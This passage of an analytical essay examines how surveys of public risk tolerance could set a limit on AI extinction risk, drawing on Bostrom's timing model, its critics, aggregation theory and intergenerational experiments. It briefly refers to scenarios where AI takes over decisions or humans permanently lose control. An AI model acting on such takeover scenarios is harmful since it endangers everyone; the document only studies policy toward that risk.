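One option is to count the whole distance from extinction to success, *G* + *L*, the same for each person. The formula then gives the mean of their tolerances, 5.2% in the example. Another is to count the gain *G* the same for each person. The person with a tolerance of 0.01% then has a loss 9,999 times as large as her gain, while for the person at 20% the loss is four times as large. The loss of the person who said zero would be infinite, which would bring the limit to zero. Even without that person, the limit is 0.04%, whereas the mean of the same four answers is 6.5%. These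 two limits differ by a factor of more than 160, and we could not determine from the survey which scale to use.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Harsanyi also assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives an example in which they don't. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, so each will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is more than five in six. Both prefer to fight, but only because at least one of them badly overestimates his chance of winning. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that the gentlemen's agreement gives society no reason to favour the duel, though they don't conclude that society should forbid it. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*.

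The same can happen with AI. Priya hopes that AI will take over most work, and Tom hopes that it will remain a tool. Compared with a world without advanced AI, each values the outcome they hope for at 10, the other outcome at −5 and extinction at −500. Both put the risk of extinction at 1%. But Priya is 80% sure that AI will take over most work if humanity survives, and Tom is 80% sure that it won't. Each of them therefore expects

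0.99 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5) − 0.01 × 500 = 1.93.

Both want to go ahead. Each would accept an extinction risk of up to 1.4%, so the mean, the median and the minimum are all 1.4%.

But they can't both be right about the chance that AI takes over work. If the true chance is 50%, each can expect to lose about 2.5. At any other probability, one does better and the other worse, but their combined expected loss is still about 5. If they agreed on the probability, whatever it was, the break-even risk for the two together would be only 0.5%. Even the minimum rule, which is supposed to protect everyone, would allow this project.

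In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a test that would detect such cases. They argue that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong, so unanimity should count only if some shared belief would lead everyone to prefer the same option. Priya would accept the gamble only if the chance that AI takes over most work were at least 67%, and Tom only if it were at most 33%, so no shared belief would lead both to accept it.

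In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) assumes that everyone is rational and can defend their preferences, so the fault doesn't lie in their reasoning. He also distinguishes what people prefer from what they have decided. If every citizen votes for the same candidate, the candidate has a democratic mandate even if the voters had conflicting reasons. A unanimous vote to go ahead with AI could likewise authorise a government to do so. But if the agreement was spurious, a unanimous survey would be poor evidence that going ahead was good for anyone.

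Agreement about the facts can also mislead. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) takes the term *complementary ignorance* from Mongin and Marcus Pivato to describe people who agree only because each has different private information. For example, an AI system might have two safeguards, either of which would prevent a disaster. One engineer has found that the first safeguard doesn't work, and another has found the same of the second. Neither knows what the other has found, so both say that a disaster is unlikely. Anyone who heard from both would conclude that a disaster is likely, but a survey that recorded only their probabilities would show that they agreed.

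A survey can reduce the problem by giving everyone the same outcomes and probabilities. If Priya and Tom both accepted that AI had a 50% chance of taking over most work, each would lower their limit to 0.5%. But somebody would have to choose that probability, and averaging people's beliefs may not be a good way to choose it.

*Robust Aggregation of Preferences* (Mudekereza, 2025; revised February 2026) examines a planner who worries that everyone's beliefs may be wrong. The first version opens with experts who disagree about AI and cites Jones on extinction risk. The planner judges each policy by how badly it might turn out if the truth differed from the beliefs she finds plausible, giving less weight to possibilities further from those beliefs. Under the paper's conditions, she adopts one person's beliefs and ignores everyone else's, rather than averaging them.

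Her reason is that an average of two theories may not describe anything. If one expert expects AI systems to obey people and puts the risk at 0.1%, and another expects them not to and puts it at 20%, a planner who uses the average, about 10%, relies on a theory that neither expert holds. But choosing one expert is also dangerous. Although the method in the first version of the paper, *Robust Social Planning*, is designed to guard against error, its planner adopts the belief under which her best policy has the highest expected welfare. If she can only go ahead or stop, and stopping counts as zero, she will adopt the 0.1% expert's belief and base AI policy on the more optimistic forecast.

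The planner can combine beliefs under stricter conditions. People's tastes must differ enough, and the ranges of probabilities they find plausible must overlap. If one expert considers anything from 0.1% to 5% plausible and another anything from 2% to 20%, the planner may use only figures between 2% and 5%. AI experts' ranges may not overlap even this much. In the 2023 exercise, the sceptics ended with a median of 0.12% and the worried group with a median of 20%.

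### Which public to count

Extinction would kill people everywhere, but most surveys cover only one country. SARA, which comes closest to measuring tolerance for this risk, surveyed only Australians, who make up about 0.3% of the world's population. If the people who bear a risk should set the limit, SARA's sample leaves out nearly everyone who should have a say.

Counting everyone equally, rather than weighting people by income, could change the result considerably. In the seven-country experiment described earlier, people in India and China favoured safety over innovation less than people in Britain, Germany and the United States did. India and China have almost four-fifths of the seven countries' population, while Britain, Germany and the United States have about a seventh of the population but around 60% of the income. Counting everyone equally would therefore give more weight to the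 countries that favoured safety less, and would probably raise the limit. The experiment didn't measure anyone's tolerance for risk, so this is an inference from the direction of people's preferences.

Economists would normally add up what people would pay rather than count heads. According to *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs*, welfare economics measures the benefit of a safety programme as the sum of what everyone affected would pay for it. Richer households can pay more, so they can add more to the total. Chevalier notes that estimates of the value of a statistical life are about half as large in Europe as in the United States, roughly in line with incomes, and in poor countries they are lower still.

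Suppose a world has nine poor people who would each accept a 3% risk and one rich person who would accept 0.5%. If everyone counts equally, the median limit is 3% and the mean is 2.75%. If the rich person will pay 20 times as much as a poor person for the same benefit or the same safety, and the government weights their answers accordingly, the mean falls to 1.3% and the median to 0.5%. The limit would be stricter because the rich person's money gave her more say than the other nine combined, and the nine would lose benefits they thought worth the risk. If she accepted more risk than the others, the same method would expose them to more danger than they had accepted. American agencies avoid this problem at home by using one value of a statistical life for rich and poor alike, and a global survey could do the same.

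Each government could instead follow its own public and regulate only the developers on its territory. The limit for the world would then be close to the highest that any country allowed, because developers could move to that country and the risk would still fall on everyone. If the five answers in the table came from five countries, the effective limit would be 20%, well above the mean. Chevalier makes the related point that if the United States restrained AI development at its own expense, other countries might deliberately add to the risk, especially those with the most to gain from immediate growth.

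An international limit would prevent this. Respondents in the seven-country experiment slightly preferred international rules to national ones. Governments would still have to agree on how to combine their publics' answers. India and China would have the most influence if every person counted equally, but the United States would if answers were weighted by dollars.

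## People who do not yet exist

Even a survey of the whole world would leave out everyone born after it. Governments already face this problem when they bury nuclear waste, since they can't consult the people of the year 3000. But those people will exist, and officials can safely assume that they won't want to be poisoned. A decision that risks extinction also affects whether anyone will be alive in the year 3000. Whether people alive today may set the limit on acceptable risk by themselves depends largely on whether those who were never born because of extinction would have lost anything.

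### Whether the unborn can lose

On the *person-affecting view*, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Extinction is then terrible because it kills eight billion people, and the absence of later generations adds nothing to the harm. The view fits the common belief that choosing not to have children wrongs nobody. But it also implies, awkwardly, that if everyone alive agreed to have no children and lived happily to the end, nothing bad would have happened when the last person died.

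People who hold this view can let the living decide, but a survey of adults would still leave out some of the people who count. About 2.4 billion people are under 18. If a catastrophe came ten years after the decision that caused it, it would also kill roughly 1.3 billion children born in the meantime, who would have been born whatever we decided.

The *total view* instead adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes an estimate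 by another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, that humanity's future could contain at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives. If so, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would save 100 million lives on average. People now alive would make up less than a millionth of those with a stake in the decision, so their tolerance for risk would hardly matter.

Many people may feel no duty to bring anyone into existence but still want humanity to continue, along with its languages, its sciences and their own families. Someone who would accept a 5% extinction risk if she considered only herself might accept only 0.01% because she wants great-grandchildren. Her answer to a survey can include that wish, so nobody has to represent the great-grandchildren separately. But her answer will reflect how much their lives matter to her, which may be far less than what they would gain from living.

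### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom is well known for arguing that future generations matter enormously, but *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) counts only people who are alive now. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else will eventually die too.

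His first model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never doing so. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would cure ageing and hold everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. They could then expect to live about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

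(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years, as in the gamble from the Australian SARA survey, the break-even risk would be one in three.

On the total view, the limit for the 1,400-year gamble would be far lower. Suppose AI gave eight billion people 1,360 extra years each and did nothing for anyone later. That would add about 10<sup>13</sup> years of life. If 10<sup>16</sup> future people would otherwise have lived for a century each, extinction would prevent 10<sup>18</sup> years of life, and the break-even risk would be about 0.001%. If AI also made every later life 10% better, the break-even risk would rise to 9%, so even the total view doesn't always require extreme caution.

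Bostrom then lets people delay the launch while researchers make AI safer. Let *m* be the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40), *n* the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Rearranging his formula for the best launch date gives the risk at which to launch:

(*m* − *n*) / (*m* + *r*).

If safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.051 and people should launch when the risk has fallen to 32%. At that point, another year of work would lower the risk by 1.6 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about two-thirds of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting would no longer save more lives than it lost.

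A risk that starts at 50% takes 8.8 years to fall to 32%. Launching then gives people now alive an average of 774 more years of life, compared with 700 if the launch is immediate. Waiting until the risk is 1% would take 76 years and reduce the average to 240, because about 85% of people now alive would die first. If the risk starts below 32%, they should not wait.

The best launch date differs from person to person. By the same formula, someone with ten years to live should accept a risk of up to 66%, and someone with 60 years only 23%. If the risk starts at 50%, the person with ten years left should want to launch immediately, and the person with 60 should want to wait nearly 15 years. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain from success. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst-off generally favors moving faster. He considers the opposite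 view, that nobody gains much from living past about 70, but thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it.

More realistic assumptions change the dates more than the general picture. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, they should wait about 15 years in the example and launch at a risk of 23%. Bostrom also allows for people valuing extra years less the more they already have, using a curvature of 0.26 from health economics. In the simple gamble, that would lower the break-even risk only from 97% to about 93%.

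In a more elaborate model, safety research goes fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. The best plan is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But a pause could go wrong, for instance by driving development into secret military programmes or by becoming permanent.

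Bostrom leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work, and writes that his results do "not on [their] own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He also warns that people's stated preferences may differ from what would serve them best. An old man with a beloved grandchild may want a later launch than his own life expectancy would justify, and other people may care about generations to come.

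### The replies to Bostrom

Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the calculation leaves out most of what people want. He expects that the average person would think it crazy to ask what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth taking for a thousand-year life. Half of SARA's respondents did refuse a 1% risk, and the declining value of extra years is unlikely to be the reason. With Bostrom's kind of utility function, someone who expected 40 more years would refuse 20 extra ones at that risk only if the curvature were at least about 0.98, nearly four times the figure Bostrom uses.

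An advocate of Bostrom's calculation could reply that people are confused about what they really want. Häggström calls that paternalism, and says he could not favour a version of it that exposed everyone to a 95% risk. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree. The disclaimer does not satisfy him either, because he thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and postponing the one that counts future generations. Bostrom has since said that he set the second analysis aside to avoid making the paper even longer, and that he might never do it.

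Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. On the online forum where he posted the paper, one critic therefore imagined a superintelligence that was certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. People would live 42 years on average, slightly longer than if it were never launched, but the critic thought almost everyone would find this outcome horrible. Yet anyone who cares even a little about later generations should prefer it to a 97% risk of extinction, since the survivors could have children.

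Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. For example, it leaves out how the gains are distributed. He added that killing people by lottery might be morally different from allowing technology to progress. That distinction may help justify a government's failure to stop a launch, but it is less help in justifying a company's decision to go ahead with one.

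Other critics objected to the person-affecting view, which one compared to the outlook of a sociopath who would kill anyone in his way. They said that people alive today care about the future of humanity, so an analysis of what is good for existing people should include that concern. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view as the whole truth, but that it may deserve some weight alongside others, like a party in a parliament. He also thinks it describes governments better than the total view does, because governments spend much more on present citizens than on people in the distant future.

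He may be right about governments, but caring less about later generations is very different from not caring at all. Another critic tested the effect of a little concern by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for everyone who might live later. In the example with a 50% starting risk, they would then wait about 22 years instead of nine, and launch at a risk of 16% instead of 32%.

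Critics also pointed out that medicine might slow ageing without superintelligence, and that Bostrom gives no probability for this. He agreed that slower ageing would be a good reason to wait longer, and the paper works through such a case. But he noted that progress so far has been slow.

### What the case for delay assumes

Supporters of delay often argue from the total view that even a small cut in extinction risk is worth a long wait. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks this argument assumes that human extinction caused by AI would destroy most of the future's value, and that supporters rarely defend this assumption. An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilisation, but AI systems that killed everyone might build a civilisation of their own. If those systems had experiences or preferences that mattered morally, the total view would have to count them,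 since it gives no special weight to any species. Most of the future's value might then survive, and the main loss would be the deaths of people now alive.

Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay rests on a preference for the human species. He accepts that someone could defend delay on the total view in other ways, for instance by arguing that AI systems won't be conscious or will cause immense suffering.

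If the comparison leaves out the distant future, delay is justified only if it benefits people who are alive now. Barnett considers a ten-year pause that cuts the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. If AI would have prevented every death during that decade, about 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die because of the pause, in exchange for lowering the extinction risk by one percentage point. If AI would only have halved the number of deaths, as in the earlier calculation, the pause would still lead to the deaths of about 4% of the population.

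Barnett's critics reply that he has no evidence that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one, and that our descendants would share far more of our values. He answers that AI lives might also be better than ours. But we know that human lives can be worth living, and we don't know whether AI lives can be. If AI lives were equally likely to have no value or to be as good as ours, extinction would still destroy half of the future's expected value. That would raise the total view's break-even risk in the earlier example only from 0.001% to 0.002%.

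Barnett's argument matters less for a limit based on what people want, because economists who respect people's preferences don't ask them to justify wanting their species to survive. But Barnett doubts that most people want this very strongly. He thinks they would prefer a century of utopia followed by painless extinction to two years of misery after which a new human population replaced them. That choice mixes survival with a great deal of suffering, so it gives little evidence of how people would weigh a small risk of extinction.

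### What people think extinction would destroy

Schubert and colleagues gave 1,251 British people a version of Parfit's comparison in which there is either no catastrophe or an unspecified one that kills 80% or 100% of humanity. A large majority ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. The researchers asked only this group which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead. Without further prompting, only 23% chose the second, the answer that treats extinction as uniquely bad.

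Someone who only counts deaths will choose the first step, because it kills four times as many people. Someone who chooses the second must think that losing humanity's future is worse than the deaths of another 60% of the people alive. Most participants apparently didn't think so, though they may not have thought about the future at all. When participants read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived, the share choosing the second step rose to 50%. When they were told that this future would be better than today in every conceivable way, the share was 77%. In an American sample, the three figures were 19%, 39% and 67%.

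More people also judged the step to extinction worse when there were fewer human deaths to distract them from it. In Britain, 44% judged that step worse when the victims were zebras, and 47% did when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them. In the United States, the effect of replacing death with infertility was smaller and could have been due to chance.

A survey of risk tolerance would face the same difficulty. If the question didn't mention the future, many people would probably answer as though only the deaths mattered. If it described a utopia, they would give the future more weight, but the description would also make success more attractive. Researchers could ask each person for the highest risk they would accept of a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, and the highest they would accept of extinction, and remind only half the sample of the future. The difference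 between the two limits would show how much people care about humanity's survival, and comparing the two halves of the sample would show how much that depends on the reminder.

People's reasons for thinking extinction would be bad suggest that they do care about people who do not yet exist. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 66% and 70% of its American and Chinese participants thought extinction within a century would be bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues), people preferred a humanity of one million people at a time that lasted 300,000 years to a larger but shorter-lived one. That preference is hard to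 explain if they cared only about how many people get to live good lives.

But when 251 Americans ranked eight goals for society, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. In another sample, where the question mentioned no alternatives, 63% agreed that it should be the very highest priority. The median American put the risk of extinction this century at 5%, but thought the risk would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to deserve top priority. In China the figures were 15% and 40%.

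Those higher figures measure how large a risk must be to become people's top priority, not how much risk they will tolerate. Someone can put hospitals first and still refuse to let a company take a 1% risk with everyone's life, just as she can refuse to let a neighbour store explosives without making explosives her main concern. Coleman and colleagues also found that people's rankings of goals barely changed when their risk thresholds did. Asking some participants first about a risk to a city of a million people cut the median risk needed for top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but those participants gave preventing extinction no more priority over other goals than other participants did.

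### Giving later generations a voice

If people forget about later generations unless reminded, one remedy is to appoint an official to remind them. Such officials depend on the goodwill of the people they are supposed to restrain. Wales's Future Generations Commissioner advises public bodies and reviews their decisions but can't veto them. Israel's parliament set up a similar commission in 2001 and let it lapse after one term.

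Researchers in Japan have tried giving the role to ordinary participants, some of whom speak as an "imaginary future generation". *Future Design* (Saijo, 2018) gives an overview of this work. In the main experiment, at Kochi University of Technology in 2014, 180 students were put in groups of three, and the groups made decisions one after another in chains. Each group chose to share either 3,600 or 2,700 yen. If it took the larger amount, both options shrank by 900 yen for the next group in the chain. In some chains, one member of each group had to negotiate on behalf of later groups, although that member's own pay still came from the present group's share.

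Groups without such a representative chose the sustainable option 28% of the time (7 of 25), and groups with one chose it 60% of the time (21 of 35). The representatives also influenced their fellow group members, 54% of whom ended up favouring the sustainable option, compared with 28% of people in groups without a representative. But about 30% of the representatives ended up favouring the option that hurt the people they were speaking for. The sacrifice was also small, about 300 yen (three dollars) each. Nakagawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) have since brought the method closer to real policy in *Consumers' values and preferences for long-term policies in multifaceted rice production*, using it to bring the perspective of people in 2050 into a discussion of rice policy.

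Extra votes may work less well than a voice in the discussion. In a related experiment, two people voted on how to divide money among themselves and a third person, who represented the future and had no vote. When one of the two received an extra vote to cast for the third, some of those without an extra vote stopped supporting an equal division and voted for more money for the present. They may have felt that someone else was now looking after the future.

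Ordinary voting can protect later players without any proxy. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues gave groups of five people a pool of 100 units, from which each person could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. When people decided individually, 68% took ten units or fewer, their sustainable share, but the minority who took more usually took enough to stop the pool refilling. Only 4 of the 18 games that continued to a second group still had a pool to pass on, and none had one by the fourth group.

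In another 20 games, each person voted on how much everyone should take, and the median vote applied to all five. All 20 pools survived. The vote let a considerate majority restrain the rest, and it reassured people who were willing to take less but feared that others would exploit them. Voting worked much less well when the result bound only three of the five players. In simulations based on the players' decisions, only 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations under that rule, compared with 84% when the vote bound everyone. A vote on AI that left out one country with advanced developers would have the same weakness.

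*Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) found much the same with 415 participants and a limit of 40 units. Groups preserved the pool 88% of the time with voting and 17% without. When people knew only that the limit lay somewhere between 30 and 50, the figures were 85% and 23%. That is encouraging for AI, where nobody knows exactly how much is too dangerous. But players gave up only 60 cents by taking a sustainable share, while a patient who votes to delay AI may give up a cure. The paper also cites research in which electing representatives to make such decisions led to less cooperation.

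The later players in all these experiments were real people, and the earlier players' choices didn't affect whether they took part. In the voting games, chance alone decided whether there would be another group, and a group that inherited an empty pool went home with less money. Extinction would leave no later group. The experiments therefore show that people will make small sacrifices for those who come after them, but they don't test whether people will make sacrifices so that later generations exist.

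A representative of people whose existence is at stake would also need to know what to ask for. On the person-affecting view, people who never exist have no interests to represent. On the total view, the representative should reject almost any extinction risk unless taking it would also improve the future, and if each possible person had a vote, 10<sup>16</sup> of them would outvote everyone alive. Whoever appointed the representative would first have to choose between these views, and that choice would largely determine the limit on acceptable risk.

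Proxies make more sense for children, including those who will be born, regardless of what we decide, before any catastrophe. Counting them would make a modest difference. In Bostrom's timing model, a newborn with 73 years ahead of her should want to launch when the risk has fallen to about 20%, compared with 32% for the average person alive today.

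## Putting a stated tolerance into a policy model

Suppose researchers had surveyed a fair sample of everyone at risk, the respondents had understood the question, someone had settled how to count children and later generations, and the public's stated tolerance was 1%. An economist with a model of growth and extinction risk could then use that number in at least three ways. She could adjust a parameter such as γ, the curvature of utility, until the model's break-even risk was 1%. She could leave the model alone and rule out any policy with a risk above 1%. Or she could run the model without the survey and compare its result with the survey's.

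### What a refusal implies about curvature

Economists often calibrate a model, which means choosing a parameter so that the model reproduces something people do. Jones does this with the value of a year of life. Choosing a parameter to match a survey answer seems like a natural next step.

Take a single gamble on unlimited consumption. If AI goes well, everyone's consumption becomes infinite at once, and if it goes badly, everyone dies. Without AI, consumption stays where it is forever. This gamble is simpler than any in Jones, but it uses his utility formula and his estimate that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. If present consumption counts as 1, a year of life now has a utility of 6. For γ above 1, greater wealth can't raise that above 6 + 1/(γ − 1). The gain is therefore 1/(γ − 1) and the possible loss is 6, so the break-even risk is

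*p*\* = *G* / (*G* + *L*) = 1 / (6(γ − 1) + 1).

The highest acceptable risk is 14% at γ = 2 and 8% at γ = 3. For someone who refuses any risk above 1%, 6(γ − 1) must equal 99, so γ must be 17.5. A limit of 2% gives a γ of about 9, and a limit of 0.5% gives about 34.

A person with a γ of 17.5 would be very cautious about money. She would turn down a coin toss that doubled her income for life on heads and cut it by 5% on tails. With a γ of 2, she would accept the toss as long as tails cut her income by less than a third.

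In *Relative Risk Aversion* (2025), Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova collected 1,021 estimates of this kind of risk aversion from 92 studies. After correcting for researchers' and journals' tendency to publish striking results, they put the mean at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. A value of 17.5 is far above both, though economists have assumed similar values. In an earlier version, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022), they found that modellers most often assume 10 and that 20 is also common. Many of those modellers cite a 1985 paper that called 10 a reasonable upper bound.

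The figure of 17.5 also assumes that nobody gets richer without AI. If consumption would grow at 2% a year anyway, people have less to gain from the gamble. With that growth and Jones's discounting, a γ of about 4.5 is enough to explain a refusal at 1%, and 4.5 is within the range for finance. So curvature could plausibly explain the refusal of a gamble on money alone.

Curvature can't explain the refusals in the Australian SARA survey, because that gamble also offered 20 more years of life, which keep their value however high γ is. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year plus the death rate. If AI raised life expectancy from 100 years to 120, the death rate would fall from 1% to 0.83%, and the value of a constant stream of utility would rise from 1/0.02 = 50 to 1/0.0183 = 54.5. The break-even risk from the extra years alone is 1 − 50/54.5, or about 8%. No value of γ lowers it to 1%, yet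 half the respondents refused at 1%. If they took "catastrophic" to mean something milder than extinction, curvature is even less able to explain their refusal.

### Other reasons to refuse

Distrust of the offer would be enough by itself to make someone refuse a 1% risk. A person of ordinary caution who cared only about herself would refuse it if she thought her chance of getting the 20 years, assuming AI did no harm, was less than one in nine.

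Concern for other people doesn't lower a respondent's limit if she wants for them whatever they would want for themselves. She then counts their extra years as well as their deaths, so both sides of the gamble grow in the same proportion and her limit stays at 8%. She would refuse a 1% risk only if she cared much more about whether others survive than about whether they live longer, or if she wanted humanity to continue for its own sake. In either case, extinction would add a loss that success doesn't balance with a similar gain.

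Others may refuse because they think nobody has the right to take this gamble for everyone. A model that weighs benefits against harms shouldn't count this objection as either, since doubling the benefits wouldn't answer it.

These reasons call for different changes to the model, but a survey that records only the refusal can't distinguish between them. Distrust should lower the benefit respondents expected, a wish for humanity to survive should raise the loss, and an objection about consent should restrict what the government may do. To know which change to make, the modeller would have to ask people why they refused and whether they would take the same risk if only their own life were at stake.

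### Counting the same worry twice

Suppose the modeller still attributes the refusal to the curvature of utility, γ. Consider a woman whose γ is really 2 and who would refuse the gamble on unlimited consumption at any extinction risk above 1%. She would gain 1 unit of utility if the gamble succeeded, so extinction must be a loss of 99 units to her. Her own life accounts for 6 of those units, and the other 93 are the value she places on humanity's survival.

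The modeller doesn't know this. He keeps the loss at 6 and raises γ to 17.5, which reduces the gain from 1 to 0.06. The break-even risk is then 1%, as it should be. Then a colleague points out that the model leaves out humanity's survival, so he adds the missing 93 to the loss, bringing it to 99. The gain is still 0.06, so the break-even risk falls to 0.06%. This is about a sixteenth of the risk the woman would accept, because he has now counted her concern for humanity twice, once in γ and again in the loss.

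The inflated γ would also distort decisions that have nothing to do with extinction. With a γ of 17.5, unlimited wealth adds only 1% to the value of a year of life, so a perfectly safe AI that made everyone rich would have almost no value in the model. Even a γ of 4.5, put into Ramsey's formula for the discount rate with Nordhaus's other figures, gives a rate of 10.5% a year. Preventing $1 million of climate damage a century from now would then be worth about $46 today. People who refused the gamble out of concern for their descendants would therefore have given the government a reason to ignore harm to those descendants.

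The discount rate can cause a similar problem. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) observe that people may fear extinction more than the same risk of their own death, since those who die individually can leave children behind. They suggest that any extra weight on extinction would add to the discount rate. But in their results for a one-off risk with γ = 1.5, raising that rate from 0.2% to 3% a year increases the acceptable risk from 0.08% to 0.28%, so a planner who feared extinction more would appear more willing to risk it.

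### Per release, per year or in total

A fixed limit avoids these problems because the modeller doesn't have to explain why people chose it. If the limit is 1%, she finds the best policy among those with a lower risk, whether people's reason was care for humanity, belief in consent or simple caution. But the limit needs a unit, and AI has no standard one equivalent to those used in other industries. Ziosi and colleagues note that regulators set limits for aircraft failures per flight-hour and for nuclear accidents per plant-year.

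Suppose companies release 12 advanced models a year for ten years and always take as much risk as the limit allows.

| What the 1% limit applies to | Total risk over ten years |
|---|---|
| Each release | 70% |
| Each year | 9.6% |
| The whole decade | 1% |

Häggström's warning about accepting a 2% risk for each new model rests on the same arithmetic. The arithmetic holds even if the risks aren't independent, as long as each one is the chance of extinction given that humanity has survived so far. If all the models might share one hidden flaw, every safe release is some evidence that the flaw doesn't exist, and the estimated risk of the next release should fall. A regulator who kept using the first estimate would overstate the total risk.

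Developers could get around a limit on the risk per release by splitting one large upgrade into ten small ones. A yearly limit prevents that but doesn't cap the total risk over many years. At 1% a year, humanity would be more likely than not to die out within 69 years.

A limit on total risk comes closest to what SARA's respondents considered, which was one risk in return for one very large set of benefits. A regulator who applied their 1% to each release would have to assume that every new model would solve climate change and extend everyone's life by 20 years. But someone would have to divide a total limit among companies, and if the first company used 0.9%, only 0.1% would remain for the rest.

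A limit on total risk is also hard to keep. Suppose humanity takes the 1% risk and survives. People who would accept another 1% for another set of benefits have no obvious reason to refuse because of a risk that has already passed. If governments ask the public again every few years, the limit on the total turns back into a limit on each decision. The only way to prevent this is to bind later voters to a choice they might reasonably want to change.

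### Whose estimate to compare with the limit

To apply a 1% limit, a regulator also needs an estimate of the risk. Growiec and Prettner list estimates that a campaign group has collected. The AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the chance of disaster below 0.01%, superforecasters at 0.38%, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10–25%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%. These figures don't all describe the same event, since some people include a permanent loss of human control. Noetel reports that AI researchers and company heads put the risk of catastrophe at 2% to 25%.

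Under a 1% limit on extinction risk, AI development may continue if LeCun or the superforecasters are right and must stop if Amodei or Yudkowsky is. Once a regulator has chosen between LeCun's estimate and Amodei's, any limit from 0.01% to 10% leads to the same decision, and most of the tolerances a survey might plausibly find are in that range. So even if the public set the limit, the regulator's choice of forecaster would decide whether development continues.

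Averaging the estimates doesn't solve the problem, because the mean and the median can lead to opposite decisions. If a regulator gives a 97% chance to the superforecasters' figure of 0.38% and a 3% chance to Amodei's upper figure of 25%, the mean is 1.1%, and the project stops. If three forecasters on a panel of a hundred said 25% and the rest said 0.38%, the median would be 0.38%, and the project would continue.

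Ziosi and colleagues note that no historical data exist for a loss of control over AI, and that regulators have little guidance on how to express such risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to leave a safety margin, for instance because a model may improve after testing or people may get around its safeguards. When the estimates differ by a factor of 60 or more, the size of that margin could easily matter more than the limit. The forecasts also cover AI as a whole over many decades, while a regulator would usually judge a single model.

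A law could limit the government's discretion by specifying in advance the forecasters, the period, the method for combining their estimates and the margin. A government could still choose forecasters likely to give the result it wanted, but it would have to do so in public and before it knew which project they would be judging.

### When the model and the public disagree

The remaining use of a survey is to check a model's results. With logarithmic utility, Jones's first model implies that a total extinction risk of 33% is acceptable. If the public would accept less than 1%, should policy follow the model's figure or the public's?

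SARA's respondents may have answered a different question, since nobody offered them the 55-fold rise in consumption that justifies the 33% risk in the model. But suppose a survey described that trade carefully and people still refused it at a 1% risk. The economists defended the model as a way to work out what people's own preferences imply, but the shape of the curve is an assumption, and so is the idea that extinction is no worse than everyone's separate death. The refusal would be evidence against those assumptions, so people's stated tolerance should take precedence over the model's result.

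The survey shouldn't set the limit if people's answers conflict with each other or depend on a mistake. If just as many people would refuse a 0.001% risk as a 1% risk, their answers can't support a limit of 1%, but they might still be a reason to distrust a limit of 33%.

Jones made a check of this kind when he called his results for γ at 1 or below unappealing. A survey would replace one economist's reaction with those of thousands of people. It could usefully start with Growiec and Prettner's results. Their planner, with logarithmic utility, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year, would accept the *certain* extinction of humanity 42 years after AI takes over. For this planner, the extra wealth before that date outweighs the losses after it, because discounting shrinks them.

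Models can also imply a much lower acceptable risk than the public does. Growiec and Prettner compare a world where AI takes over all important decisions and growth rises to 30% a year with one where people stay in charge and growth is 1.75%. In the first world, everyone dies immediately if the AI's goals are wrong. The second column of the table gives the highest risk their planner would accept. The other two columns follow from their formulas, but they don't report them.

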